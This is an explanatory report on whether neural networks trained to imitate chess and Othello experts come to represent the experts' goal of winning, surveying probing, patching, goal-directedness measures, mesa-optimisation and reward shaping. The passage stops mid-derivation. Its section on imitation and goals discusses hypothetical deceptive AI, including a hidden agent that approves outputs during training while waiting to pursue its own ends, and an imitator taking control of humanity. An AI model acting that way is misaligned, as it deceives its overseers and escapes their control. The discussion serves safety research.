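# Does imitating a goal-directed expert make a neural network represent the expert's goals? Evidence from board games

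## What is being asked, and why study it in board games?

Imitation learning trains a neural network to reproduce the choices of an expert. In chess, Go or Othello, the expert can be a strong human player, a game program (an engine), or a procedure that tries out many continuations before choosing a move. The expert picks moves to win, but the training doesn't reward winning and only pushes the network's predictions towards the expert's moves. Such networks can still play well, which raises the question of whether they learn the expert's goal as well as its moves.

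*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a chess puzzle in which White has exactly one winning move. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. Suppose two networks both play the knight move. The first ranks it top because it estimates that the move wins. The second makes no such estimate and plays the move because experts did so in many similar positions in its training games. Nobody could tell them apart by watching them play this position.

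If a white pawn is added on f4, it blocks the rook's path to h4 and there is no checkmate. The first network should then stop playing the knight move. The second might keep playing it, but with enough examples it could also learn that experts don't give up a knight when the rook is blocked. It could learn further exceptions the same way without ever estimating who is winning, so it is hard to tell from play alone whether a network represents the expert's goal. In this report, a *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for the outcome the player is after and helps select moves because they lead to that outcome. Good moves are weak evidence of a goal representation, and so is an internal signal that rises and falls with the winning chances but has no effect on the choice of move.

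### Policies, values and the copying loss

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each legal move in a position. A *value estimate* is the estimated probability that the side to move will win from that position, and an *action-value* is that estimate if it plays a particular move. In the puzzle above, a good policy puts nearly all its probability on the knight move. A good value estimate is close to 100%, as is the knight move's action-value, and every other move has a lower action-value.

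A network can learn any one of these without the others. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a network of each kind on positions from 10 million human games, labelled by Stockfish 16, the strongest conventional chess engine. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, and the researchers converted its scores into win percentages. The state-value network learned to predict the percentage for a position, and the action-value network learned to predict it for a position plus a move. The third network learned to predict only the move Stockfish rated highest. This is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's move from the position by supervised learning, with no reward.

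The quantity that behavioural cloning minimises, its loss, is short enough to write out. For a position s in which the expert played the move a*,

loss = −log P(a* | s),

where P is the probability that the network gave to that move. If the network gave it probability 1, the loss is 0. At one half the loss is about 0.69, and at one tenth about 2.3. The result of the game appears nowhere in the formula. Nor does it matter how the network spreads the rest of its probability. On any single example, putting 40% on a move almost as good as the expert's costs exactly as much as putting 40% on a blunder that loses the queen. A value-trained network receives that difference as data. A cloning network could only infer it, if it does so at all, from the pattern of expert choices across many positions.

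The three DeepMind networks also differ in how their outputs become moves. The cloning network plays its most probable move. For the other two, code written by the programmers chooses the move. With the action-value network, the code picks the legal move with the highest score. With the state-value network, it picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. A value network can therefore estimate the chance of winning accurately without containing anything that steers towards a win.

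*Search* means generating several possible lines of play, evaluating them and comparing them. *Look-ahead* means using information about later moves in a line of play to choose the present move, and it requires only one line. The *principal variation* is the best sequence of moves for both sides. In the puzzle, it is three moves long (knight, pawn, rook), counting each player's turn as one move.

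AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, joins search and network together. It learns by *self-play*: starting from random parameters, the program plays both sides of every game. Its network has two output layers, or heads. The policy head gives move probabilities p, and the *value head* gives an expected result v. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a long series of simulated continuations. Each simulation favours moves that the policy head rates as likely, that have led to high-value positions so far, and that the search has not yet visited often. The *visit counts* record how many times the search tried each move, and AlphaZero chooses its move from them. When the game ends, its result z is +1, 0 or −1, and training reduces

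loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures how far the predicted result was from the real one, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term is the behavioural-cloning loss again, with a spread of visits in place of the expert's single move. In it, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. If 450 of the search's 600 visits went to the knight move, the policy head's target for that move is 75%. So AlphaZero's policy head also learns by imitation, but the search it imitates already uses AlphaZero's own estimates of who is winning.

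Playing strength is usually measured by an *Elo* rating. A 200-point gap corresponds to roughly a 75% win rate for the stronger player (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, *Maia-2*). Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. On the chess site Lichess, for example, the largest DeepMind network had a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

### Looking inside a network

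Most of the networks in this debate are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, each of the 64 squares is a token. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 768 numbers per square. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and the output heads use its final state. The numbers the network computes as it processes an input are its *activations*.

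Researchers have four main tools for examining them.

- A *probe* is a small model trained to read some property of the position or game from the activations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, read off the contents of chess squares with 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Without that baseline the first number would mean little.
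- *Activation patching* replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Jenner and colleagues took the second activation from a slightly altered board, much like the puzzle with the extra pawn.
- *Ablation* removes a component or sets it to zero, to find out what depended on it.
- *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations in order to change behaviour.

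A probe can find information that the network never uses, so a probing result is weak evidence about how the network picks moves unless one of the other methods supports it. A probe can also miss information that the network does represent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on Othello games, and their linear probes for black and white discs did only slightly better on it than on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did work on Othello-GPT when they classified discs as belonging to the player on the move or to the opponent.

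### Why board games suit the question

The rules of a board game state what counts as winning. If the expert were a driver or a writer, researchers would first have to work out what the expert was trying to do.

Engines also supply a best move and a likely continuation for almost any position, which researchers can compare with a network's internal estimates. These answers are very good but not perfect. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which a Leela-style network gave 92.8% to the only move that draws and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish scored the position at +7, which normally means a trivial win, even after examining 11 billion positions. An experiment that treats the engine's evaluation as the truth will therefore occasionally count a network's correct estimate as an error.

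Perhaps the biggest advantage of board games is that researchers can control the training signal. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games between people. Nobody was trying to win the random games, so they contained no goal to learn, and anything that appears in both copies probably comes from learning the rules. The DeepMind networks allow a different comparison because they all learn from the same engine and differ only in the kind of answer they are trained to predict.

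Plain memorisation is also fairly easy to rule out. Karvonen sampled 100 games played by his network, and by the tenth turn every one had become a sequence of moves that did not appear in the training data. Li and colleagues retrained their network without any games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on ordinary test games.

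Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may reward look-ahead unusually strongly. A network that learns to look ahead in chess is therefore weaker evidence about what networks learn in other domains, such as language.

### What each network learned from

People often describe these networks by the moves they copy, which can hide a second training signal. Maia-2, from Tang and colleagues, predicts the move that a human of a given rating would play against an opponent of a given rating. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced its successor, Maia-3, which predicts these moves more accurately. Both networks also have a value head that learns from the results of the games, and Maia-2's developers balanced its objectives so that each contributes equally to training.

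| Network | Training target | Value output? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Next move in 20 million games of random legal moves | No | Li and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | Next move in about 112,000 human tournament games | No | Li and colleagues |
| Chess-GPT | Next character in transcripts of 16 million human games | No | Karvonen |
| DeepMind, behavioural cloning | Stockfish's best move | No | Ruoss and colleagues |
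| DeepMind, state-value | Stockfish's win percentage for a position | Yes, the only output | Ruoss and colleagues |
| DeepMind, action-value | Stockfish's win percentage for a move | Yes, the only output | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Maia-2 | Human move at given ratings, facts about that move, the legal moves, and the game result | Yes, a single score for the result | Tang and colleagues |
| Maia-3 | Human move at given ratings, and the game result | Yes, win/draw/loss | Monroe and colleagues |
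| AlphaZero | Visit counts of its own search, and the game result | Yes, expected result | Silver and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | Visit counts of a search guided by a Leela network, and the game result | Yes, win/draw/loss | Jenner and colleagues |

A value head matters even if we study only the policy, because the two heads share one body and training on game results changes the residual stream that the policy head uses. If a probe finds an estimate of who is winning inside Maia-2, the obvious explanation is that the developers trained it to have one. The same finding in Chess-GPT or the DeepMind cloning network would be much more interesting, since neither had the game result as a separate training target. The cloning network's expert chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, but the network's training targets were only the chosen moves.

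Leela is the awkward case, and it matters because some of the most detailed work on the inside of a chess network, including the evidence for look-ahead, comes from studying it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its training. Leela plays games against itself, running a tree search guided by a Leela network for every move. The network's policy head suggests which moves to explore, and its value head predicts the result from each position the search reaches. Moves with a better predicted result get more visits. The policy head then learns to match the visit counts, and the value head learns to match how the game ended. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from searches that an earlier Leela model had already run, so its training was entirely supervised prediction.

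Leela's policy is in one sense an imitator, since it learns to copy a Leela network plus search. But it is not a pure imitator, because game results also shape it. They do so indirectly, by training the value head that guided the search it copies, and directly, through the body it shares with its own value head. The networks in Monroe's 2024 paper have three value heads each. One learns the final result, another learns the estimate that the search produced during self-play, and the third learns an average of the search's estimates over roughly the next six moves. Because these networks are explicitly trained to forecast how the game will go in the near future, finding such a forecast inside them would be very little evidence of what a network can learn by copying moves.

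## What would count as a network representing a goal?

A network that estimates who is winning isn't necessarily trying to win. People who say that a chess network "understands" the game may mean any of four things:

- It encodes the position, so its activations carry information about which piece stands where.
- It estimates who is winning.
- It looks ahead, using information about later moves to choose the present one.
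- It represents winning as the outcome that its moves serve.

### How the four claims come apart

A network can encode the position without estimating who is winning. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games had to track the discs to predict legal moves, but information about who was ahead would not have improved its predictions. Similarly, a chess network trained to predict random legal moves would need to represent that a bishop pins a knight to its king, because the knight then can't legally move. It could ignore whether the pin helps either player, since that doesn't affect which moves are legal.

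Estimating who is winning doesn't require looking ahead either. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and the side with more points usually wins. A network that added up these points would have a fair estimate. But in the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then gives checkmate with a rook on h4, its score for White would drop by three points just before White wins.

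A network could also look ahead without aiming to win. It might learn that when experts play the rook to h4 in such positions, they have usually just given up a knight on g6. Expecting the rook move could then lead it to give the knight move a higher probability. To do this, the network need not represent the rook move as a win, or even as the end of the game. It could treat the move as another step in a familiar sequence, like the fifth move of a well-known opening.

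For the claim about winning to hold, the network would have to choose the knight move because of where it leads. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. One of its examples is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, of how actions change that state, and of reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads and adds up the predicted reward, so anyone looking for its goals can start with the reward model. A network that only outputs moves has no separate reward model. It could still predict and evaluate outcomes implicitly, and the paper leaves open how much such networks do this.

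The four claims don't quite build on one another. For example, an action-value network, together with code that plays its highest-scoring move, chooses moves because they lead to wins, but the network need not represent any line of play longer than one move.

### Does a goal need an explicit state?

In 1977 the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* in "A Cure for the Common Code?". He recalled a programmer's criticism of a rival chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett added that nothing in the program explicitly stated that it should get its queen out early (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reproduces the passage).

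Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described several ways this could happen. The program might consider its pieces from least to most valuable and stop at the first acceptable move. If it also rates aggression highly, few early moves by the lesser pieces will be acceptable, and it will reach the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this case bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

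On Cummins's view, a chess program wouldn't represent the goal of bringing its queen out early even if its code included an instruction to do so. A program that executes such an instruction has a disposition to move its queen, much as a rubber band has a disposition to stretch when pulled. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it doesn't represent the instruction it executes.

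Cummins also compares novice and expert appliance repairers, and the comparison fits imitation learning well. The novice wants the appliance to start, knows that it won't start unplugged, and infers that someone should check the plug. The expert just follows a rule to check the plug if the appliance doesn't start. A cloning network is trained only on the equivalent of someone checking the plug. It might learn the reasoning behind the action or only the rule, and Cummins expects the two kinds of system to make different errors.

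In *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, Spitzer (2016) argues that a system can really represent something *tacitly*, through its dispositions alone. She uses Dennett's example of a pocket calculator, whose circuits add correctly without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Spitzer argues that the circuits carry information about how to add and have the function of carrying it, which on her account is all that representation requires. By the same reasoning, a cloned network that reliably finds winning moves tacitly represents how to win. But knowing how to win isn't obviously the same as having winning as a goal.

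Fodor's opposing slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He accepted that people have tacit beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. But he held that when a belief or desire causes an action, some state with that content must occur in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Dennett along these lines. It argues that rules for handling representations can remain implicit, and that since the chess program never consults a rule about its queen, Fodor's theory doesn't predict that the program contains one.

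That reply is helpful for neural networks. A network that always plays to win doesn't need an activation meaning "the aim is to win", because the aim never varies. Its weights could simply favour whichever moves it rates as winning. But the likely result of each move does vary from position to position, and Fodor's standard requires an explicit state for it. That state could be a pattern of activations and needn't resemble a sentence. So it seems reasonable to require an explicit state for the outcome and to let the preference for winning be tacit. If a tacit aim were enough, every strong imitator would have the goal of winning, and there would be little left to investigate.

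### Judging goals by behaviour

Dennett himself held that we can attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This is roughly how people attribute goals to each other, and anyone playing against a strong cloned network would benefit from assuming that its goal is to win.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The calculation starts with a utility function U that says how good each outcome is, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then compares the player's behaviour with a family of model players, which pursue U with different degrees of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, a model player chooses action a in situation s with probability

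π_β(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]),

where E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of the action. At β = 0 the model player chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a sequence of decisions, a related quantity that allows for later choices replaces the expected utility. The score of a player with policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ],

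where n is the number of available actions. In other words, the score is how much better the best-fitting model player predicts the actual choices than random guessing does.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model player has β = log 2, which makes it choose the cheese with probability 0.8. The model's predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

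Suppose a network imitates its expert perfectly, giving every move the same probability as the expert does in every position. The MEG formula depends only on the player's move probabilities, the utility function and the environment, not on how the player arrives at those probabilities. Against the same opponents, the network therefore gets exactly the expert's score. This holds whether the utility function rewards winning, drawing or trading queens, and it would also hold for a lookup table of the expert's moves. On Dennett's view the scores should be equal, because assuming a goal is equally useful for predicting the expert, the network and the table. But this means MEG can't show whether the network works the way the expert does.

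The measure has other problems when applied to real networks, which are imperfect copies. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the starting position and so face different situations afterwards, as could happen in chess if they chose different first moves. A player that always finds the quickest way to lose can also score as highly for "winning" as one that always wins, unless the measure gives negative scores for doing worse than chance. And if the utility functions are flexible enough, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so "play the move Stockfish would play" describes a perfect clone of Stockfish at least as well as "win" does.

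On the mechanistic view, whether a system has a goal depends on which internal states produce its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining a network's internal algorithm might identify its goals more robustly than behavioural methods would, although in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable.

*Machine learning, functions and goals* instead judges whether a system is an agent by how it learned. It argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because that training depends on the effects of their outputs, and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. By that standard, a chess network trained to imitate expert moves isn't an agent, whatever researchers find inside it. That may be right about agency, but a network that isn't an agent could still contain a state that represents winning and guides its moves.

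### Four tests of an internal state

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. Each criterion suggests an experiment, and research on animal behaviour suggests also testing for flexibility.

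Decoding is the easiest to pass. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories on which representing something is a matter of carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. It offers the Othello-GPT probes, which had an error rate of only 1.7%, as a compelling example. That standard is too generous for present purposes. The position largely determines who is winning, so any network that encodes the position carries information about the winner, whether or not it has worked out who that is. (Probing experiments therefore need careful controls.)

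To test for use, researchers change the state and check whether the move changes in the predicted way. The change has to match the prediction because damage to almost any part of a network can change its moves. In the puzzle, lowering the network's estimate for the knight move should make it switch to the next-best move rather than a random one.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran a test of this kind on a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze by reinforcement learning, not imitation. They found that 11 of the 128 groups of activations in one layer tracked the cheese's location, and replaced those 11 with activations from other mazes. The network's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the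 activations affect the route mainly, though probably not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's location.

The test of error checks whether errors in the internal state lead to bad moves. Suppose the extra pawn on f4 blocks the checkmate, but the network still plays the knight move. An internal estimate that wrongly rates the move as winning could explain this choice. But if the estimate correctly rates the move as losing, something else must be choosing the moves.

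*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) leaves this criterion out of its definition of representation, calling it redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out as well. Errors are useful evidence whichever definition is right. When a network's estimate is accurate, the estimate and the expert's habits usually favour the same move. A wrong estimate can favour a different move, and the network's choice is then evidence of whether it is using the estimate or copying the habits.

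Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this pattern in a language model that navigated grids to reach a goal square. They used a probe to decode the model's internal map of each grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of that agreement is probably luck, since there are only four directions and two are often equally good in an open grid. In mazes with a single route to the goal, the figure was 37.4%. The causal evidence was weaker still. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect, and patching changed the model's choices only when it covered all layers.

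The flexibility test comes from experiments on habits. *Investigating habits* describes an early one in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, with no reward available, those that hadn't trained for too long pressed less. An animal acting purely from habit should have kept pressing as before. *Hierarchical Action Control* accordingly defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its consequences and their value.

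The pawn on f4 changes the result of the knight move. Changing the value of winning is much harder, because a cloning network normally has no input for setting a different goal. A programmer could make Stockfish play to lose by reversing the sign of its evaluations, and its search would then look for efficient ways to get checkmated. Researchers would have to find something inside the cloning network that they could change to similar effect. If the network only played worse after the change, that wouldn't show that it represented a goal, because damaging a network also makes it play worse.

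Mini and colleagues came fairly close to this in their maze. They could often steer the network toward a location they chose by raising one of 32,768 activations, though moving the real cheese worked better. But the edit arguably changed where the network represented the cheese as being, not whether it went for cheese, so it was more like planting a false belief than changing a goal. Similarly, in chess, an edit that makes a network represent the board incorrectly may produce sensible new moves without affecting any goal.

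Failing the flexibility test is weaker evidence than passing it. A network could choose each move for its expected result and still fail, because its preference for winning might be fixed in its weights, leaving no state that researchers could reverse.

For a state that seems to stand for winning, the checklist is:

1. Decoding: can a probe read from the activations who is winning, beyond what it could work out for itself from the encoded position?
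2. Use: does changing this state, and as little else as possible, change the move in the predicted way?
3. Error: when the state is wrong, does the network play the move that would make sense if it were right?
4. Flexibility: if researchers change the aim and leave the network's picture of the board alone, does it play competently for the new aim?

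## Does good copying require knowing what the expert wants?

As Karvonen's sampled games showed, a cloning network soon has to predict moves in games it has never seen. To do that well, it needs some regularity that holds across positions, and the most obvious one is that the expert picks moves that help it win. This is the main reason to expect a good copy to learn the expert's aim. The strength of this reason depends on what other regularities could predict the moves, and on how much of the aim can be inferred from them.

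### Aims as compressed behaviour

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for network parameters that give a low loss. They examined when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*.

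One of their examples is a program that has to output the path through a single long maze. A general path-finding procedure is shorter than a list of every turn, so a training process that strongly favours short programs might find that procedure, which would solve other mazes too. Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) have a vast number of positions, but one high-level strategy, search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them. Random labels, by contrast, have no pattern that a classifier could use to compress them.

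They also give a small model of why variety matters. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation and each needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend the budget on tuning the network's response to each situation, or on building a network that does x bits of optimising for itself whenever a situation arises. If building such a network costs f(x) bits, each situation gets a total of

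(P − f(x)) / N + x.

One more bit of internal optimising adds one bit in every situation, but building it takes about f′(x) bits, which leaves each of the N kinds of situation with about f′(x)/N fewer bits of tuning. The extra bit is worth having as long as f′(x) < N. With three kinds of situation, it has to take fewer than three bits to build, but with a million kinds it can take almost a million. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it doesn't fit chess neatly because positions overlap. A network that learns to spot a knight attacking two pieces at once can use that knowledge in a great many positions, so the effective N is much smaller than the number of positions.

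The paper comes closest to discussing imitation when it considers modelling humans. People often pursue aims, so a system that predicts them may need to reason about how they do so, and could then use the same reasoning itself. Predicting human behaviour might even require something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". The paper offers this as a possibility and mostly discusses reinforcement learning.

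Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that if a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations learns to imitate someone's decisions, it should end up approximating the process behind them, which involves planning. Krueger used humans as the example, but the argument requires only that long-range planning be a good model of how the expert decides, which is arguably truer of Stockfish than of most people. In the comments, Krueger traced the argument to an intuition that a preference for simplicity favours something like planning over something like a lookup table.

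A network could instead learn thousands of partial rules about pins, open files and exposed kings, which would take far less space than a table and needn't involve winning. "Win" is a very short description of what Stockfish is doing, but getting from that description to a move takes a lot of computation. Stockfish can examine a huge number of continuations, while a cloning network has to answer after one pass through a fixed number of layers.

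Hubinger and colleagues expected a preference for short descriptions to favour optimisers, and a limit on running time to favour heuristics already worked out during training. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach an optimiser if a half-built one predicts no better than the heuristics it would replace. Even so, they thought it plausible that a network without built-in search would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Such networks now play well, so researchers can examine them for signs of a learned search.

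The pressure to save computation could also produce a network with an aim that is easier to compute than the chance of winning. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans care about food and pain more directly than about spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A chess network might similarly favour material and a safe king because they usually go with winning, without estimating the chance of winning. So I think the compression argument makes it likely that the network represents some summary of what is good for the player, but it doesn't show that this summary is the expert's actual goal.

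### Would the copy pursue the goal itself?

Krueger worried that a network is unlikely to recover the expert's planning process exactly, and that a slightly wrong version could be dangerous. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, while the imitator infers planning with no such limit. Krueger also listed reasons this might not matter: small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless, people may act on context that the imitator lacks, and developers could choose models that can't plan. Krueger ended the post significantly uncertain about how serious the problem is.

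Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans extremely poorly. As they reconstruct Krueger's argument, "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and the imitator learns the simpler idea wherever it fits the data. They object that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but plan perfectly in a few special ones would be oddly complicated.

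The same objection applies in chess, where the cloning loss penalises a network for playing better than its expert. In the position that Stockfish evaluated as a trivial win and a Leela-style network correctly evaluated as a draw, a clone of Stockfish would minimise its loss by repeating Stockfish's mistake. A network trained to copy a weak human would be penalised even more for playing brilliant moves. Cohen and Hutter add that nobody could collect a dataset of only optimal human actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal. Chess is an exception, at least in endgames with seven or fewer pieces, where complete databases give perfect play. A network trained on those databases could fit its data equally well by copying the expert or by playing perfectly.

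An imitator might still represent the expert's goal. Cohen and Hutter allow that one could contain a subroutine for means-end reasoning, because simulating people may require it. They argue that such a subroutine would need a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and that the imitator would supply the inputs that help it predict a person. The subroutine might output a plan for manufacturing computers by sending emails, but no computers would be made unless something sent the emails. In a chess network, such a subroutine could find a winning move and pass it on as a prediction. The subroutine would then represent a goal, though arguably the expert's rather than the network's own.

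They are more sceptical of goals that don't help with prediction. They consider a network that contains both an accurate simulation of a human and a separate agent, which approves the simulation's outputs during training while it waits for a chance to pursue its own ends. They point out that approving outputs takes no intelligence, so they expect training to replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. By the same reasoning, a cloning network that represents winning probably does so because this improves its predictions of the expert.

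It is less clear what an imitator would do in situations its data doesn't cover. No dataset includes a person who suddenly gained the power to rule everyone else, so the claim that an imitator with such power would behave like a normal person requires a good deal of extrapolation. The need to extrapolate to more ordinary new situations is also the best argument that an imitator learns the expert's goal, because it's hard to see how a network could predict a goal-directed player's moves in a completely unfamiliar position without doing some of the player's computation.

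Copying a goal-directed player may differ from having the player's goal. A chess player who becomes more capable gets better at winning, while a network that copies the player gets better at reproducing how the player already played. If the player started trying to lose, a network that kept training on the player's new games would learn to do the same. Its aim would then look more like "do what this player does" than "win". A network that had finished training would carry on with the old aim, unless it had also learned what makes the player switch.

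A commenter on a post by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that a model has to simulate a goal-directed agent to predict one well. But because the model must cover everything the agent might do, the commenter thought it would put less emphasis on goal-directed reasoning than a model trained by reinforcing its own successful outputs. Adding rewards also weakens the safety argument. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a reward-trained agent close to an imitator doesn't reliably control it.

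### What an expert's moves reveal

How much a network could learn about the expert's goal depends on what the moves reveal, and this has a fairly exact answer if we assume a simple model of the expert. Suppose the expert chooses moves by the same rule as the model players in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, with β written as 1/T:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T).

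Here Q(s, a) is the action-value, with a draw counting as half a win, and a lower "temperature" T means more reliable play. Taking logarithms and comparing two moves gives

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / T.

The sum in the denominator cancels, so we can tell from the expert's probabilities how much better one move is than another, but not how good either is. The table shows two positions with three legal moves each, for an expert with T = 0.1.

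| Move | Action-value in position A | Action-value in position B | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.50 | 72.7% |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.40 | 26.8% |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.5% |

In both positions, the second move is 0.1 worse than the best and the third is 0.5 worse, which makes them e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 times as likely as the best. The player is close to winning in position A and the game is even in position B, but a perfect clone would give the same output in both. If a probe found that the clone's activations encoded how close the player was to winning, the network would be computing something it didn't need for its output in those two positions.

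This assumes that we know T. If we don't, even the size of the differences between action-values is uncertain, because values of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65 with T = 0.05 give the same probabilities again. Filan (2020) describes the general difficulty when introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah. People don't pursue their goals optimally, so to infer a goal from behaviour we'd need to know how they fall short, which we don't know either. Shah's project tried to learn both the goal and how people fall short of it at the same time.

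Labels that give only the best move contain even less information. The DeepMind cloning network's target in position A would be the same whether the other moves were worth 0.89 and 0.88 or 0.10 and 0.05. The network may still learn a little about how close moves are in value. When two moves are nearly equal, small quirks of the engine determine which one it picks, so a network that can't predict those quirks should spread its probability over both. But a network that could predict Stockfish perfectly would put all its probability on Stockfish's move, and its output would no longer show that the two moves were close.

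### Different rewards, same play

The shift from position A to position B is an example of something more general called *potential-based reward shaping*. Take White's point of view and choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each position. Then add an extra reward whenever the game moves from a position s to the next position s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In chess we can set it to 1, since a late win is worth as much as an early one. Over the rest of a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

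[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero once the game is over, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever moves the players make. Every action-value in the starting position therefore falls by Φ(s₀), and the ranking of the moves doesn't change. If position A has a potential of 0.40, for example, action-values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40 become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.00.

For example, let Φ be White's lead in material. White now gets a reward for every piece it captures, a penalty for every piece it loses, and a final penalty equal to whatever lead remains at the end. Partway through a game, White's rewards look like those of a player who likes collecting pieces, but its best moves are exactly those of a player who only wants to win. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any extra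 reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least some environments.

So a network could choose its moves using an internal score that differs from the chance of winning by a different amount in every position. It would play the same moves as a network that used the actual chance of winning, but a researcher who compared its scores across positions would conclude that they were often badly wrong about who was ahead.

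### How the rules narrow it down

Much of this ambiguity disappears if the values have to agree from one position to the next and the only reward comes at the end of the game. A position that is good for one player must be equally bad for the other, so

Q(s, a) = 1 − V(s′), where V(s) = Σ_a P(a | s) Q(s, a)
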